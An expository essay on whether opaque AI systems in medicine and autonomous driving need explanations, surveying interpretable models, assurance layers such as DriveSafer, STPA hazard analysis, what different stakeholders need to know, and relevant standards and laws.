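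American screening programmes widely adopted computer-aided detection for mammograms in the 1990s and 2000s, after good results in preliminary studies. According to Oakden-Rayner, patients did not benefit, and the systems may have caused harm. A randomised trial in clinical use would measure a system's effect directly, but such trials are slow and expensive, and a failed one can ruin a product. Measured outcomes may be enough in principle, but that doesn't justify deploying a system whose outcomes nobody has measured.

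An examiner grants a human driver a licence after a short drive, without being able to inspect the driver's brain. But the examiner can assume that anyone who recognises a pedestrian on a zebra crossing will also recognise one elsewhere, which nobody can assume of a trained network. A network's learned error is also present in every car with the same software, whereas one driver's bad habit affects one car. If a million cars each encounter a certain scene once in ten years, the fleet encounters it about 270 times a day. Once someone has found the error, however, a single update can correct every car.

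### Explanations that mislead their users

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) cautions against requiring explanations in health care and recommends rigorous validation instead. Part of the reasoning, as summarised in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025), is that an explanation differs from a justification. A heat map may correctly show that a model based its diagnosis on a shadow in the left lung, but the doctor still has to know whether the shadow is a tumour.

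Doctors may also fail to act on what an explanation shows. The University of Michigan's Michigan Engineering describes an experiment in which clinicians received advice from a model deliberately biased to associate signs of age, such as low bone density, with pneumonia. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. The drop in accuracy measures the harm done by the biased model. It doesn't show that the explanations made matters worse, but they didn't protect these clinicians as their advocates hope.

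Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations by citing a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists looking for lung lesions in X-ray images were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the system highlighted the relevant areas than with the black-box system alone. The radiologists were also more likely to follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge contrary results. In one study, uninformative explanations produced about as much trust as real ones, and in another, teams of people and AI systems did worse with explanations than without.

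These findings are compatible, because the effect of an explanation depends on the task, the user and the quality of the model. A radiologist who can see a lesion for herself can check the highlighted area, but someone who can't may just find the advice more convincing. A hospital therefore has to test whether its own doctors make better decisions with the explanations, just as it would test the model.

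### Models that people can understand from the start

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also distrusts explanations, but argues instead that developers should build interpretable models for important decisions. Developers restrict the form of these models so that people can follow the calculation.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again after release. It requires more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but a model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, was about equally accurate. Needing fewer entries also prevents mistakes. If people mistype 1 per cent of entries, 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 2 per cent of forms with two entries.

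Rudin objects to explanations of black boxes because they are usually simplified second models. If the second model agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong in the remaining cases, and the user doesn't know which those are. If it always agreed, nobody would need the original. Even a model that agrees closely can give a false account of how the original works. For example, if a program predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, a second model could imitate its predictions well by using race, which the program itself doesn't use.

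This is a serious problem for substitutes such as the residual replacement model, which reproduces most of a ViT's class score with readable features. It doesn't affect experiments on the original network. If an engineer paints out a reflection and the model then detects the pedestrian, the engineer has learned something true, though incomplete, about that model and that image. Hatherley and colleagues argue more broadly that scientists learn much from idealised models that are literally false. They cite a study in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input.

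The main dispute is whether models must lose accuracy to be interpretable. Rudin calls this a myth. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved the predictions much more than the choice of algorithm did.

Most of this evidence comes from tables in which each column has a meaning, such as the age of a cable, whereas a single pixel value in a photograph means very little. Rudin accepts that deep learning has large advantages in computer vision and that interpretability is harder to define there, but she believes developers can build some forms of it into vision models without losing accuracy. In ViTs, however, the local attention windows that Shi and colleagues tested tied features more closely to the object's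 position but reduced accuracy. Shi and colleagues were not trying to build an interpretable model, so their result shows only that this one restriction reduced accuracy.

A less accurate model can be safer if it helps people notice its mistakes. Suppose an opaque model misses 20 of 1,000 tumours and the radiologist catches 5 of those, so together they miss 15. An interpretable model misses 40, but its reasoning helps the radiologist catch 30 of them, so together they miss 10. If the radiologist catches just 20 of the 40, they miss 20 together, and the opaque model is safer. Neither side can settle this without measuring how people and models perform together.

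Developers can also make only part of a system readable. A ViT might produce a list of pedestrians with their positions, and a short program might decide when to brake. Engineers could then inspect the whole braking rule, but if the ViT left someone off the list, they still would not know why. Guan and colleagues note that structured intermediate results help with debugging, but that correct ones do not guarantee a safe action.

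### Containing an opaque planner

Engineers may still be able to limit what the planner does even if nobody can make it understandable. Guan and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a learned planner proposes a path and a separate assurance layer checks it. The layer might reject any path that leaves the road, breaks the speed limit or comes too close to a collision, and switch to cautious braking. Engineers then have to verify only the layer, which can be much simpler than the planner.

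The layer's limits are hard to set. Limits that are too strict make the car stop constantly, and needless emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions, but limits that are too loose let dangerous plans through. Guan and colleagues therefore want researchers to report what triggers the layer, how often it intervenes and how those interventions affect the car's progress.

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) presents a system that works partly this way. It builds on DiffusionDrive, a planner that uses cameras and lidar (distance measurement by laser) to propose several paths for the next four seconds.

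During training, DriveSafer adds penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to others and moving jerkily. The penalty for closeness at each moment is

max(0, d_col − d)

where d is the distance between the car and another road user and d_col is the smallest acceptable distance. If d_col is 2 metres, a path that passes a cyclist at 1.2 metres gets a penalty of 0.8, and one that passes at 3 metres gets none. The system averages these penalties over all moments and all nearby road users.

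On the road, DriveSafer would then proceed as follows:

1. The planner proposes paths and ranks them.
2. The system makes variants of the top path by changing its direction and speed by 5 per cent and shifting it sideways by less than a metre. It also keeps the second and third paths.
3. An added part of the network predicts where other road users will be.
4. The system scores every candidate with these predictions and a map of the drivable area.
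5. The car follows the candidate with the best safety score.

A car at motorway speed may travel 100 metres in four seconds, so a slight change of direction at the start can be enough to move it well clear of an obstacle.

The researchers tested DriveSafer on 12,146 recorded scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark in which other road users don't react to the car. They counted a plan as a catastrophic failure if it led to a collision, left the drivable area or departed seriously from the intended direction.

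| Result | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failures | 653 | 340 |
| Plans that left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
| Collision score (100 is best) | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Overall score (100 is best) | 88.1 | 90.3 |

The share of catastrophic failures fell by nearly half, from 5.4 to 2.8 per cent, but that is still far too high for a driverless car. Sural and Rajkumar did not report how much of the improvement came from the new training and how much from the check. Even the best candidate may still be dangerous. DriveSafer also lacks a simple component that engineers have verified separately, because its check relies on a learned prediction.

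Nearly all the improvement came from plans that no longer left the road, while the collision score hardly changed. A plausible reason is that the map shows the edge of the road even if the network has misjudged it, whereas the positions of other road users come from the same network that proposed the path.

Suppose this network fails to detect a pedestrian and the planner proposes a path straight ahead. The system looks for road users close to that path, finds none in the network's predictions and gives the path a good safety score. It would do the same for every variant. The check can correct a bad decision about a pedestrian the network has detected, but it can't correct the failure to detect one.

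A checker helps much less if it fails in the same cases as the planner. If a planner misses 100 of 100,000 pedestrians and a checker with independent sensors misses 1 per cent, both systems miss only one of those 100 on average. If the checker uses the planner's perception, it misses all 100. A second network trained on similar images would probably fall in between, because it may have difficulty detecting the same pedestrians. If it missed half of the 100, the two systems together would miss 50 pedestrians, 50 times as many as the assumption of independence implies.

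A better design would give the checker its own source of information and a very simple rule. For example, a lidar or radar could measure the distance to the nearest solid object ahead, and a short program could brake if this distance was less than

vt + v² / 2a

where v is the speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking deceleration. At 50 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the limit is 19 metres. The program doesn't need to recognise the object as a pedestrian, and engineers can check every line of it. They still have to show that the sensor works in rain and dust, and that it doesn't stop the car for a floating plastic bag.

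Containment therefore reduces the need to understand the planner but doesn't remove it. Engineers must still know which mistakes the planner and the checker might share, and the rule covers only dangers that they can describe simply. They can easily require a car to stop before hitting something, but no comparable rule limits a tumour detector that wrongly reports that tissue is healthy, because recognising the mistake requires a doctor or a second model to read the same image.

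### Analysing hazards before they occur

Engineers can look for shared mistakes and other dangers while they develop a system. Older methods, such as fault trees, mostly start from components that break. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), engineers model the system as a control loop and look for ways a control action could be unsafe. The action may be missing, wrong, mistimed, or too long or short. For example, a request for the driver to take over may be missing even if every component works as designed.

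Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extend this method to end-to-end driving in *UniSTPA*. They argue that ordinary STPA treats a learned driving system as a single black box and considers only its use on the road. UniSTPA also covers information gathering, data preparation, training and verification. It examines the modules inside systems that keep perception, navigation and planning separate but train them together.

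The researchers applied it to an automated motorway driving function. The table traces two of the hazards from the unsafe action to the proposed remedy.

| Step | Small obstacle on the road | Request to take over |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car doesn't keep a safe distance | The car doesn't hand over control safely |
| Unsafe action | Training leaves the perception module poor at detecting debris | The system doesn't alert the driver when it leaves its operating domain |
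| Possible causes | Too few examples, poor labels, unsuitable network design | Insensitive monitoring, slow communication, wrong threshold, inconspicuous alert |
| Requirements | Collect and label images of small obstacles, improve the network design | Monitor conditions better, send alerts faster, revise the threshold and the alert |

The possible causes in the last column closely resemble what NHTSA later asked Tesla about. An engineer can list them without interpreting any weights, as long as the developer discloses how it collected the data, trained the model and set the thresholds.

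The method "decomposes" the black box, as Kou and colleagues claim, but only down to the level of modules. Analysts can use it to list a lack of training examples as a possible cause of missed debris, but not to determine whether this is the cause in a given network. It also works less well for a network without separate modules. The case study was done on paper, with no driving tests, so it doesn't show that the resulting requirements would prevent accidents. The method also can't guarantee a complete list of hazards, because people have to think of them.

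The researchers also propose monitors for the car's motion, perception and planned path. Depending on the risk, the system would ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance, activate additional functions or shut down. The monitors interact with the perception and planning modules they supervise, so without independent information they can miss a pedestrian for the same reason the planner does.

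### What different people need to know

*Data over dialogue* (2025), Joshua Hatherley's doctoral thesis on AI in medicine, criticises explanation methods because their purpose is often vague, even though what counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking. A driver, an engineer and an accident investigator have different questions and very different amounts of time to consider the answers.

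| Person | Question | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, such as a driver or doctor | Should I rely on the system now? | Known limits, timely warnings, error rates in similar cases |
| Engineer | What should we change? | Weights, activations, reference statistics, training data, the released model |
| Investigator | What happened, and could it happen again? | Raw sensor data, timed logs, the exact software version, a way to rerun it |
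| Regulator | Who may use the system, and under what conditions? | Test methods and results, failure rates by condition, records of changes |

A driver with two seconds to react can't study a heat map, but can respond to an instruction to brake. A doctor usually has more time. Suppose a radiologist sees a small tumour near the chest wall and the model reports healthy tissue. A heat map can't show whether the model is right. If the hospital knows that the model misses 30 per cent of small tumours in that area, the radiologist has a good reason to trust her own judgement. Hatherley and colleagues recommend combining explanations with this kind of information, and with an account of how the developers designed the system and tried to avoid bias.

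Engineers need to understand both how a model reaches an output and how it came to work that way. Hatherley and colleagues cite the philosopher Anders Søgaard, who calls a lack of the first kind of understanding inference opacity and a lack of the second training opacity. An engineer who traces a missed pedestrian to a feature that responds to reflections has reduced inference opacity. To prevent the error in the next model, the engineer also has to find out which training images produced the feature.

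Investigators depend most on records made before the accident. If the manufacturer has overwritten the software version that was in the car, nobody can rerun the scene with the pedestrian moved or the glare removed. Nobody can tell what the camera software discarded, either, if the car stored only the processed video. Better interpretation methods can't recover the missing software or the discarded image data.

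A regulator needs the power to demand tests and records, but it rarely needs to interpret the weights itself. It can also receive confidential files, as in the Tesla investigation. When it does, public trust depends partly on the regulator's competence, because outsiders can't repeat the analysis.

### What standards and laws require

Current rules differ in how much explanation they require and in whether they are binding. For road vehicles, developers who comply with ISO 21448 must identify the conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, and show through analysis and testing that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the whole life of AI components, including training data and monitoring after release. It requires a reasoned safety argument, which explanations of the model can support. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO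 can publish sooner than a full standard. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives explanation a larger role. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is non-binding guidance, EASA distinguishes the explanations that pilots and other users need during operation from those that engineers and investigators need during development or after an incident. If a system cannot be explained well enough, EASA says that additional measures, such as monitoring and a conventional backup, should reduce the remaining risk.

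The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deploying organisations to interpret the output and use it properly. Developers must also prepare technical documentation, build in automatic logging and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties directly to many medical devices, but for cars and aircraft it leaves them to each sector's rules.

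In the United States, most medical devices that carry significant risk need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices with AI recommends that manufacturers describe the model and its data, test the model on relevant groups of patients and tell users about its limits. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that ignores it may find authorisation harder to get.

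| Document | Explanation | Tests and records | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Causes of hazards, not individual outputs | Hazard analysis and test evidence | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Possible support for the safety argument | Safety argument, data and monitoring | No |
| EASA concept paper | Yes, suited to the user's role | Test evidence and operating records | No |
| EU AI Act | Enough to interpret and use the output | Documentation, logs and accuracy | Yes, from the dates above |
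| FDA draft guidance | Description of the model and its limits | Test evidence, including for patient groups | No, but authorisation is |

None of these documents requires a developer to explain what each part of a neural network does. US law comes closer by exempting some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so a ViT that reads scans needs evidence of its performance even if its developers can explain how it works.
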